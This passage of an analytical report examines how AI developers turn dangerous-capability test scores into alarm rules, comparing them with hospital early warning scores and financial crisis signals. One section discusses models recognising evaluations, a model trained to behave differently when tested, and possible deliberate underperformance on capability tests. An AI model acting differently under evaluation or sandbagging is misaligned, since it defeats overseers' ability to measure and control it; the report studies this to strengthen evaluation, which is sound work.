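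The software that organises a model's work, called a scaffold, also affects its scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Each combination had three attempts per question. Changing only the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from tools, because the simplest scaffold had a somewhat different set. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds built by stronger models improved a small model's score in all 72 runs, though the tasks tested reasoning about beliefs and deception rather than dangerous skills. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which elicitation affected results on some tasks more than switching to another model version.

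Starace's experiment also shows how a software fault can distort results. A defect in the connection to one provider's models stopped some attempts from finishing, mostly under the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduced the apparent 28-point gap to 14 points. A reader could not tell from the final accuracy figure that some of the failures came from the software.

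A smaller fault affected several dangerous-capability tests at once. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the standard instructions for three of four knowledge tests gave models an answer format with a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the sign, and the software treated their otherwise clear answers as missing. The developer removed the sign before scoring. Without that correction, all three tests would have understated the same model's capability for the same reason, and a vote among them would not have exposed the error.

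Question format can also be a coupling factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models the same 200 pattern puzzles in two formats. When models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5%. A set of multiple-choice tests could therefore overstate one model's ability and understate another's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that relying on multiple choice will also distort assessments of biological, chemical and hacking risks, but leaves testing this to future work.

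Indicators can also fail together when they share a grader. McFadyen and colleagues used one AI model to mark both the medical and the expert-knowledge answers, so a bias in that model could affect both benchmarks.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scores can overstate capability when test items resemble a model's training data, but does not estimate by how much. Several tests could leak together if their questions came from the same published source. The paper also notes that models can solve some tests on biological sequences from simple features such as sequence length. If two tests allowed the same shortcut, their scores could agree without measuring biological skill.

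A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this recognition in the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary-use prompts. At each model's best layer, it ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

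Recognising a test is different from deliberately doing badly on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on how much recognition matters. Recognition increases with model size, and an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But another study found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In a third, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

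These studies do not establish how often models underperform on dangerous-capability tests. A model that did so consistently could lower all its scores at once, which is close to what the beta-factor model assumes. More tests of the same kind would then give little protection.

### Correlated capability and correlated error

Scores also rise together because some models really are better at many things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

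A factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one such component explained 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half for a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. The share also depends on the type of test. *CogBattery* (2026) found only 39% across 54 models on tasks adapted from human psychology.

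A strong general component weakens the case that dangerous capabilities will be specialised. If a model that becomes dangerous in biology usually improves in hacking and AI research too, several indicators may rise together, so requiring a second vote causes fewer misses. However, the benchmark correlations still allow large differences between domains. Suppose a model scores 3 standard deviations above average in biology and the correlation with hacking is 0.68. If the relationship is linear, its expected hacking score is 2.0 standard deviations above average, with a spread of 0.73 around that value. A hacking indicator with its threshold at 2 would provide the second vote only about half the time.

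These correlations may also overstate how closely capabilities move together in new models. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from many years inflates the correlations, because old models do badly on almost everything and recent ones do well. An alarm has to distinguish among recent models. Krakauer found that the general component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Because the later group is so small, the fall is suggestive at best.

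Developers' choices can also create or break the correlation. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers separately improve many skills because customers want them all. The second component in its data slightly supports the contingent explanation. This component separates out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the models that score highest on it are all from Anthropic's Claude family. A developer that trained a model heavily on biology could break the usual pattern. Epoch AI says its overall capability index may give a highly specialised model a low score even if the model is very capable in its own field.

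Correlated error, by contrast, makes agreement between indicators less informative but leaves the dangerous capability as specialised as before. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to separate correlated error from specialisation using question-level results from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor, but some pairs of questions remained correlated even after their best-fitting statistical models accounted for general ability and for what each benchmark measures. Some of these pairs spanned two benchmarks, which suggests shared features of the tests as well as overlapping skills.

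The distortion was greatest among the highest scores, the range where an alarm would trigger. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for other influences, only one model in the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. The adjustment removes benchmark-specific skills as well as noise, so the change in ranking does not mean that nearly all the top scores were wrong.

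A designer cannot determine which kind is present from a correlation across models alone. A more direct check is to keep the model fixed and change one part of the testing, such as the scaffold, the budget or the grader. If several scores move together, that part of the testing is a shared source of error. The designer can then count the affected tests as fewer independent tests, while still allowing that a new model may be dangerous in only one domain.

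### Stuck indicators

A stuck indicator gives the same result whatever the model can do. If it is stuck on, it always votes for the alarm, so a k-of-n rule needs only k − 1 votes from the other n − 1 indicators. If it is stuck off, the rule needs all k votes from the other n − 1.

| Intended rule | One indicator stuck on | One indicator stuck off |
|---|---|---|
| k-of-n | (k − 1)-of-(n − 1) | k-of-(n − 1) |
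| Any one of 5 | Always fires | 1-of-4 |
| 2-of-3 | 1-of-2 | 2-of-2 |
| 2-of-5 | 1-of-4 | 2-of-4 |
| 5-of-5 | 4-of-4 | Never fires |

With the usual hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 5%, one indicator stuck on raises the 2-of-5 rule's false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 18.5% and lowers its miss rate for a broad capability from 3.1% to 0.8%. One indicator stuck off lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.4% and raises the miss rate to 8.4%, the same effect as the test that did not run in the earlier example. In either case, the developer is using a different rule from the one it chose, possibly without knowing it.

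Stuck scores also shift an average. Suppose an alarm requires a mean of 60 over five scores out of 100. If one score is stuck at 100, the other four need to average only 50 to trigger the alarm. If it is stuck at 0, they need to average 75.

A saturated benchmark, on which nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, usually stays triggered whichever model is tested, as some tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have. It may once have separated safe models from dangerous ones, but now both exceed the threshold. Krakauer suggests measuring the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. When it is close to zero, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Under the any-one rule, one such benchmark is enough to make the developer respond to every model, which should be a deliberate choice.

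An indicator is stuck off if the model cannot properly attempt the test. The time limit may be too short, a required tool may be missing or a filter may block the questions. An indicator can also be partly stuck. In Starace's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 79% of its attempts on the harder questions with one scaffold. If unfinished attempts count as wrong, a model with that completion rate could score at most 79% and would never reach an alarm threshold of 80%.

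Every model may score low because none has the capability, so zero spread alone does not identify this problem. Evaluators can check the test records for unfinished attempts and formatting errors, and run the test on a model already known to have the capability.

Lundteigen (2007) explains that operators repair a detected dangerous failure immediately, while a hidden one remains until something reveals it. One strategy is to shut the plant down during every repair. Lundteigen and Rausand model a less drastic strategy, in which the system moves to its safe state once n − k + 1 channels are known to have failed, leaving fewer than k working. A two-out-of-three (2oo3) group can then keep running with one known fault, but a second known fault shuts the plant down.

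For an AI alarm, the equivalent of a safe state is to postpone the decision that depends on the alarm, such as a release. If one of three redundant biology tests is out of service, the developer can use the other two, provided it records whether the rule is now 1-of-2, which is the cautious choice, or 2-of-2. If the only biology test is out of service, tests in other domains cannot replace it. The developer should record the result as missing, not as below the threshold, and either delay the release until it has a replacement test or respond as if the biology indicator had fired.

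## What hospitals and financial supervisors found when they compared the rules

Developers of AI alarms have very few confirmed cases of dangerous capability to test a rule against, while hospitals and financial supervisors have many more recorded events. A large hospital has about three deaths, cardiac arrests or unplanned transfers to intensive care a day, and economists have dated dozens of currency and banking crises. Researchers in both fields have run competing alarm rules over the same records and counted how many events each rule would have caught.

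### Extreme signs and added-up scores

Nurses on hospital wards regularly measure patients' vital signs, such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. Some hospitals use single-parameter triggers, an any-one rule under which staff call an emergency team if any sign is extreme. Others use an early warning score, which gives each sign points for its distance from normal and adds them up. This is a form of averaged-score rule because, with a fixed number of signs, a threshold on the total is equivalent to a threshold on the average.

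The best-known example is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians of London published in 2012. Six of its seven components can each score up to 3 points, and the seventh adds 2 if the patient is receiving oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review by a doctor, and a total of 7 triggers a call to an emergency team. The two invented patients below have normal blood pressure, are alert and are breathing ordinary air.

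| Sign | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Pulse | 105 | 1 | 135 | 3 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 1 | 37.0 °C | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | | 3 |

A threshold of 5 on the total catches patient A but misses patient B, while a trigger on any sign that scores 3 catches B but misses A. NEWS uses both, so it has the kind of single-score override described earlier. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017), part of the current version, NEWS2, classes a lone score of 3 as low-to-medium risk but still calls for an urgent response on the ward.

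### The rules compared on the same patients

The largest comparison favours the added-up score, NEWS. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of the ability of the physiological components*, applied NEWS and 44 published sets of single-parameter triggers to 2.2 million sets of vital signs from one English hospital. They checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

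The 44 sets of triggers caught between 19.6% and 71.2% of the readings that preceded such an event, with false-alarm rates between 1.5% and 28.5%. NEWS at a threshold of 7 caught 44.5% with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. Some sets caught more than NEWS did at that threshold, but always with more false alarms. When Smith and colleagues varied the NEWS threshold, NEWS did better than every set of triggers at the same false-alarm rate. Smith had been a member of the group that developed NEWS, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the comparison is fair because every rule used the same readings.

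Counting abnormal signs works almost as well as adding points. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning*, classed each of the seven parts of NEWS as normal or abnormal and triggered an alarm when three were abnormal. This is a 3-of-7 vote with low individual thresholds, since even a one-point deviation counts as abnormal.

| Measure | NEWS, total of 5 | 3-of-7 vote |
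|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes with a trigger in the previous 24 hours | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Sets of readings that trigger | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| Patients triggering per day | 118 | 145 |

With the vote, staff don't have to add up weighted points, which they sometimes get wrong on paper charts. However, it produces 15% more triggers for about the same detection. Most of the information in NEWS therefore seems to come from which signs are abnormal, and the size of each deviation adds a little more.

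A much smaller study appears at first to favour the any-one rule. For *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (2023), Van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues fitted surgical patients with wireless sensors for pulse, breathing, oxygen saturation and temperature. Staff could not see the readings. The researchers later simulated several alarms on data from 46 patients, who had 15 complications between them, and counted a complication as detected early if an alarm came in the 24 hours before treatment began.

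| Alarm | Complications detected early | Alarms per patient per day | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any extreme sign, hourly sensor data | 87% | 2 | 83.6% |
| Score of 3 or more, hourly sensor data | 80% | 2 | 85% |
| Score of 5 or more, hourly sensor data | 67% | 1.2 | 83% |
| Score of 5 or more, nurses' measurements | 27% | 0.1 | 54% |

How often each alarm could fire may explain most of the gap between the first and last rows, where the any-one rule appears three times as good at detection and 20 times as demanding. Nurses took readings about three times a day, while the sensors gave a reading every hour. The measurements also differed slightly, because nurses recorded blood pressure, which the sensors did not, and left out the breathing rate about half the time.

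The first three rows give a fairer comparison because they use the same sensor data. At a threshold of 3, the score produced as many alarms as the any-one rule and caught 12 complications instead of 13. Even the gap between 87% and 67% amounts to three complications. With only 15 complications in total, the 95% confidence intervals for those two rates are roughly 62% to 96% and 42% to 85%, so the study cannot show which rule detects more.

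False alarms accumulate quickly with repeated measurement. In one study, at a threshold of 5, recalculating the score every minute gave 31 alarms per patient per day, compared with 0.8 when the researchers averaged the readings over two hours. Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration*, found a similar effect in 1,529 admissions. A score calculated every minute detected 55% of the patients who needed urgent escalation, compared with 51% for a periodic score, but warnings rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per patient per day. The two scores used different formulas, so frequency does not account for the whole difference.

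In the surgical study, low oxygen saturation, low temperature and fast breathing produced most of the any-one rule's alarms, and at least 80% of those were false. The false share was 30% or less for high pulse and high temperature. The sensors' temperature readings were 0.9 °C lower than the nurses' and their breathing-rate readings were 9.4 breaths a minute higher, but the thresholds came from scores designed for manual measurements. Van Rossum and colleagues could not tell which breathing measurement was wrong. The same mismatch between thresholds and measurements can arise when an AI developer changes its test software but keeps the old thresholds.

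### What an override for one extreme sign costs

Adding an override to a score can only add alarms and detections, so the question is how many extra alarms it raises for each extra detection. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues calculated this in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, using 942,887 sets of readings taken over 488 days at the same English hospital. They compared alarming only at a total of 5 with alarming at a total of 5 or any single score of 3.

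| Measure | Total of 5 only | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor per day | 220 | 307 |
| Adverse outcomes detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of adverse outcomes detected | 93.6% | 96.3% |

The override adds 87 calls a day and detects one more outcome about every 11 days. That is about 1,000 extra calls for each extra detection, compared with about 74 calls per detection using the score alone. Jarvis and colleagues describe the gain as a 3% improvement in detection and conclude that the extra work is disproportionate.

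The override reduces the share of missed outcomes from 6.4% to 3.7%, a fall of more than 40%. By the formula used earlier, it is worth having if missing one of these outcomes is more than about 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary call. That ratio might seem reasonable for a death if every warning prevented one, but not every warning does. If one in ten of the additional outcomes caught were prevented, there would be about 10,000 unnecessary calls for each outcome prevented.

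The override performed poorly because a lone score of 3 was not very dangerous in these patients. When a total of 3 came from one extreme sign, the odds of an adverse outcome were about a quarter of those at a total of 5. Low temperature was an exception, since a reading of 35.0 °C or less carried a higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping an override but setting it at more extreme values.

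Their estimate may also be biased against the override. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one extreme reading is easier to notice and treat than several mild ones. Prompt treatment would have made single extreme readings look safer than they are.

In a study of frail older patients, the single-sign trigger added far fewer alarms per extra event detected. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, followed 511 patients in three Belgian hospitals and tested a version of NEWS adapted to old age. Adding the single-sign trigger to a threshold of 5 produced about 14 extra alarms for each extra event detected, 13 of them false. For ordinary NEWS, their figures imply 10 or 11.

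Most of the difference between 14 and 1,000 probably comes from what each study counted. About 91% of the Belgian events were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics, fluids or oxygen, which are far more common than deaths and cardiac arrests. Baeyens and colleagues also counted each set of readings taken before an event, whereas the English study counted each outcome once. The same override can therefore look efficient or very inefficient depending on the event it is meant to catch.

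Baeyens and colleagues still recommend leaving the single-sign trigger out of the rule for calling the doctor. When one sign is extreme, they want the nurse to measure all the vital signs again immediately to find out whether the extreme value was temporary.

The strongest recent case for single signs comes from a US federal hospital that uses 14 of them. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) reviewed 182 calls to the hospital's response team. Two-thirds of the patients moved to a higher level of care, and 58 went to intensive care, but only 10 of the 182 would have reached a NEWS total of 7.

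This study has several problems as a comparison of rules. It includes only patients for whom a single sign had triggered a call to the team, so it leaves out anyone whom NEWS would have caught and the single signs missed. Gazmuri and colleagues also appear to have calculated the NEWS total from the signs that led to the call, without adding points for milder changes in other signs. And 47% of the triggering signs, including staff concern about the patient's condition, had no equivalent in NEWS. Much of the single-sign system's advantage may therefore come from monitoring more signs, which a score could also include.

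### Whether the alarms help patients

Predicting an event is useful only if the response changes the outcome, and the evidence that it does is weak for both kinds of rule. Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, brought together 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. Early warning scores predicted short-term deaths fairly well. In emergency departments, NEWS had an 88% chance of ranking a patient who died within 24 hours above one who did not. But introducing such scores had inconsistent effects on deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. One meta-analysis found fewer unexpected deaths, but the evidence came mostly from studies that had not assigned patients or wards at random.

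Gazmuri and colleagues cite a 2021 Cochrane review that similarly concluded that early warning and rapid response systems together may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions. Their own hospital had 0.8 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions, well below the 1.4 to 11.8 reported for other hospitals in the same federal system. That rate is based on three arrests, and the study had no control group.

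A hospital in Seoul reported better results after it added a score to its single-sign triggers. Before August 2016, staff telephoned the emergency team when a patient met any one criterion or worried them. The hospital then added software that calculated a score and alerted the team automatically at 7 points. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) compared patients with scores of at least 7 before and after the change. The median delay before the team was called fell from 60 to 34 minutes, and the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 38.5% to 27.2%.

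The new rule and the automation were introduced at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. The patients may also have differed, because the study included only those the team had attended, and automatic alerts probably brought in milder cases. The share of visits that ended with advice alone rose from 13% to 38%. Na and colleagues adjusted for several differences and still found lower odds of death, but other changes in care over nearly seven years could have contributed.

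### Warning signals before financial crises

Economists have used similar rules to look for countries heading towards a crisis. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) introduced the signals method in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They studied 15 monthly indicators, such as exports, share prices and the real exchange rate, in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses its threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months.

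The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, with each month counted as a separate test. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. For each indicator, Kaminsky and her co-authors chose the threshold that gave the lowest ratio. The real exchange rate had the lowest ratio of all the indicators, 0.19, so it was about five times as likely to give a signal in the two years before a crisis as at other times.

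The ratio is a poor guide to choosing an alarm rule because it keeps improving as the rule gets stricter. We can see this in the earlier example of five independent indicators, each with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 22.6% | 99.8% | 0.23 |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 96.9% | 0.023 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 83.7% | 0.0014 |
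| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 16.8% | 0.000002 |

The 5-of-5 rule has by far the best ratio but misses 83% of the cases. Later researchers, including Alessi and Detken (2011) in *Quasi Real Time Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, dealt with this by choosing thresholds according to how much a policymaker dislikes each type of error.

Kaminsky (1999), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, combined the indicators into composites. One composite adds up the signals, weighting each by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. The real exchange rate gets a weight of 5.3, but an indicator with a ratio of 1, which carries no information, still gets a weight of 1. The optimal rule for independent indicators uses logarithms and would give that indicator a weight of zero, so this composite gives too much weight to its weakest indicators.

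These methods did less well on crises that happened after their designers chose the thresholds. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) tested how well three models proposed before 1997 would have predicted that year's Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third, the signals method, was somewhat informative but unreliable.

Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability*, tested a stricter rule for banking crises, which gave a signal only when credit and asset prices were both unusually far above their long-run trends. They used only data that would have been available at the time. In their sample of 38 crises, high credit alone preceded roughly four in five. The combined rule caught only about half but gave far fewer false signals.

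They required both signals because falling asset prices do the most damage when people have borrowed heavily against them. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Assessing the Risk of Banking Crises – Revisited*, added property prices and found the results encouraging for the crisis that began in 2007. However, domestic indicators cannot show banks' losses on foreign assets, and those losses brought the crisis to Germany and Switzerland.

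### How far these results apply to AI

The hospital comparisons favour added-up scores largely because illness tends to affect several vital signs. An infection can raise the pulse, temperature and breathing rate together, and a patient with one extreme sign often develops others by the next round of measurements. Averages do well when warning signs appear together or in quick succession. Credit and asset prices also tend to rise together before a banking crisis.

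Illness does not always affect a second vital sign before an emergency, though. Van Rossum and colleagues cite a study by Rothman and others in which 32% of life-threatening events followed abnormalities in several vital signs, 27% followed an abnormality in only one, and 41% followed none. Nearly half of the events with any warning therefore had it in only one sign. If emergencies with only one abnormal sign are this common in medicine, where the signs belong to one body, an AI designer has little reason to assume that dangerous capabilities will always appear in several domains.

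A points total, like an average, limits how much one score can count. If a developer gave each of five AI domains up to 3 points and set the alarm to go off at a total of 5, an extreme score in biology alone could never trigger it.

This changes the value of an override. In the English hospital, the override produced about 1,000 extra calls per extra detection because the total score had already caught almost everything. Suppose instead that 10% of the hospital's 3.2 daily outcomes were visible only to the override, and that it caught all of them. The same 87 extra calls a day would then work out to about 270 per extra detection. If half the outcomes were visible only to the override, the figure would be about 54, fewer than the 74 calls per detection from the score alone. A designer should therefore consider what share of dangerous models would be specialised before applying the hospital's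 result to AI alarms.

Requiring two signals together, as Borio and Lowe did, makes sense for AI when the harm depends on both of the capabilities being measured. In the earlier example of an insider attacking critical infrastructure, the attacker must move between machines and evade the security software. A model that could help with only one of these would not complete the attack, so an alarm for that threat could reasonably require both signals.

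AI developers also have too few events to make comparisons like these. The English study of the override covered more than 1,500 adverse outcomes. Even if an AI alarm had fired for all three models so far confirmed as dangerous, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. If it had fired for 15 out of 15, the lower limit would be 82%.

With more events, hospitals can also replace fixed rules with fitted ones. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, used about 38,000 hospital stays to develop and test a model that includes blood tests and changes over the previous 12 hours. At its highest alert level, 60% of alerts were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at a threshold of 7. The model can also allow for patients whose breathing is always fast, who set off NEWS2 repeatedly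 without getting worse. Yet several standard machine-learning methods trained on the same records did worse than NEWS2. An AI developer with a handful of confirmed cases would have little chance of fitting reliable weights and no good way to tell whether it had succeeded.

Repeating a measurement is also easier in a hospital than in AI testing. A nurse can recheck an extreme reading within minutes, and a loose sensor is unlikely to give the same error after someone refits it. Rerunning the same AI test may not expose an error, so a developer would need a different test of the same skill to get the benefit of the Belgian recheck.

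Hospitals also find out quickly whether an alarm was right, although treatment can hide the answer. If a doctor responds to an alarm and the patient recovers, the records may show a false alarm. Baeyens and colleagues reduced this problem by counting urgent treatment as an event. An AI developer that withholds a model after an alarm has a more severe version of the problem, because it never observes what the model would have done in use. It could count an alarm as correct if more thorough expert testing confirmed it, but the recorded error rates would then depend on how good that testing is. The developer would also need to run the same tests on at least a random sample of the models that set off no alarm, or it could not discover its misses before they caused harm.

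## How AI developers combine test results into alarms

AI developers publish their alarm rules in safety frameworks and their test results in reports on individual models. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Magic, according to METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the frameworks in the comparison's 2024 edition used capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do or help people do. Tests measure these capabilities only indirectly, so a developer also needs a rule for deciding from the scores whether a model has reached a threshold.

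Google DeepMind and OpenAI assess each domain separately and use the any-one rule across domains, so danger in one domain is enough to trigger a response. A model that is dangerous only in biology can set off an alarm without a high hacking score. Choosing a rule is harder within a domain, where a developer may have to combine results from a dozen challenges, several sets of questions and the opinions of experts.

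### Google DeepMind's early alert

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company follows four steps to get a warning before a model reaches a CCL.

1. Evaluators run "early warning evaluations" that test the model against specific threats.
2. They compare the evidence with an alert threshold, which should flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.
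3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts where needed.
4. The company draws up a response plan. Most plans apply safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights. If staff find the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

An alert threshold is partly a forecast, so moving it can be justified even after a model has crossed it. Suppose experts expect a model to reach the CCL at 80 points on some test, scores rise by 5 points a month and the company tests every three months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 65. If a closer assessment shows that the CCL really corresponds to 95 points, the threshold can rise to 80. If the CCL estimate stays at 80 but progress doubles to 10 points a month, the threshold should fall to 50, and Google DeepMind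 also allows for changes in that direction. A reviewer should ask which of these estimates has changed, because raising the threshold without a new estimate only makes the alarm less sensitive.

The company's biology results show how hard this is to check from outside. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. It then revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning and showed no significant change on a virology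 test.

The company's analysis of Deep Think suggests that the old threshold may have been too low. But the definition of the danger and the point at which the alarm fires changed at the same time, so an outsider cannot tell how much each change contributed to the difference. The company kept its safeguards for this domain, which limits the harm if the new threshold is too high.

The alert threshold also depends less on test scores alone than it used to. In 2025 Google DeepMind tied it to a set of evaluations, but under version 3.1 it can also draw on expert assessments and other information. The written response has changed as well. In version 1.0, from 2024, Google DeepMind planned to put deployment or development on hold if a model reached the thresholds before safeguards were ready, or to take further measures such as more precise tests.

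Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks below the critical capability levels (CCLs). An outside reviewer welcomes them in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* because they trigger a proportionate assessment before the risk becomes severe. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to AI research and misalignment, but not yet to hacking.

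Within each domain, the company combines results differently. The table draws on the Gemini 3 Pro report and on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| Domain | Main indicators | How they lead to a decision | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Question sets, attempts by experts to extract help, outside trials | Experts weigh all the evidence together | Below the alert threshold |
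| Hacking | Challenges solved | A count, then harder tests and expert review | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Manipulation | Changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour | Comparison with people who saw arguments on flashcards | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research | Scores on research engineering tasks | An average | Below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment | Tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation | Severe harm would require both abilities | Below the alert threshold |

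A model goes through all this only if the company decides it needs a full assessment. The first release of a new frontier model normally gets one. For later versions, Google DeepMind first checks for meaningful new capabilities, using information such as the model's size and its performance on general benchmarks. A version with extra biology training might look ordinary on general benchmarks and so never get the full biology tests. If this check kept half of the specialised models out of the full assessment, it would halve the alarm's hit rate for them, however good the later rule was. The company may also run lighter versions of the early warning tests at this stage, which would reduce the problem if they cover every domain.

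### Counting hacking challenges

Google DeepMind tested hacking skills, such as scouting a network and staying hidden, with a set of 50 challenges and concentrated on the 12 hardest. The model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and the company counts it as solved if at least one succeeds. This is an any-one rule applied to attempts, so more attempts raise the chance of a solve, as the table shows for independent attempts.

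| Chance of success per attempt | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% |

Counting one success is reasonable here because a real attacker can also try many times. False alarms are the usual drawback of an any-one rule, but the risk is small here because a model is unlikely to capture the hidden "flag" in a challenge by luck. However, the number of attempts varied with the model and the difficulty of the challenge, so a higher count may partly reflect more attempts.

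Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and was above the alert threshold. It had found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11. Experts read the records of those attempts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both the intended way, and left them in the count, which would otherwise have been nine.

The company then used 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. Each may require a model to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines inside and exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them end to end, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

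This works much like a 2-of-2 vote, because a model is found to have reached the CCL only if it crosses the alert threshold and then does well enough on the follow-up. If the alert catches 95% of dangerous models and the follow-up confirms 70% of those, the two stages together catch 66.5%. Requiring agreement is more defensible here than across domains, because both sets of challenges concern hacking. The company also kept its hacking safeguards in place after the alert, so a mistake in the follow-up would not leave the model unprotected.

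It is less clear that a score of 0 out of 13 rules out the CCL, which concerns how much help a model gives to people carrying out high-impact attacks. A model that completed every stage except the last in all 13 simulations would also score zero, and a skilled attacker might be able to do the last stage alone. Google DeepMind says that automating part of an attack can reduce the resources it takes. The number of attempts also matters. At the 95% confidence level, no success in 200 attempts suggests a success rate below about 1.5% on that challenge, whereas no success in 10 is compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The conclusion did not depend on the zero alone, because experts reviewed the results before the decision and outside testers also found that the model had more difficulty with hard tasks.

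Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. It also reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind again found the model below the CCL after additional tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had reached the threshold too, so the alert no longer distinguishes between the company's strongest models. The decision now depends on the harder tests and the experts.

### Averaging AI research tasks

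For AI research, Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. For Gemini 3 Pro, it left out two that need internet access. The model gets 16 two-hour attempts at each task. On most tasks, Google DeepMind takes the highest of the 16 scores, then averages across tasks on a scale where a human-written solution scores 1. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Taking the highest score therefore favors the model within a task, but averaging across tasks lets low scores on some offset high scores on others.

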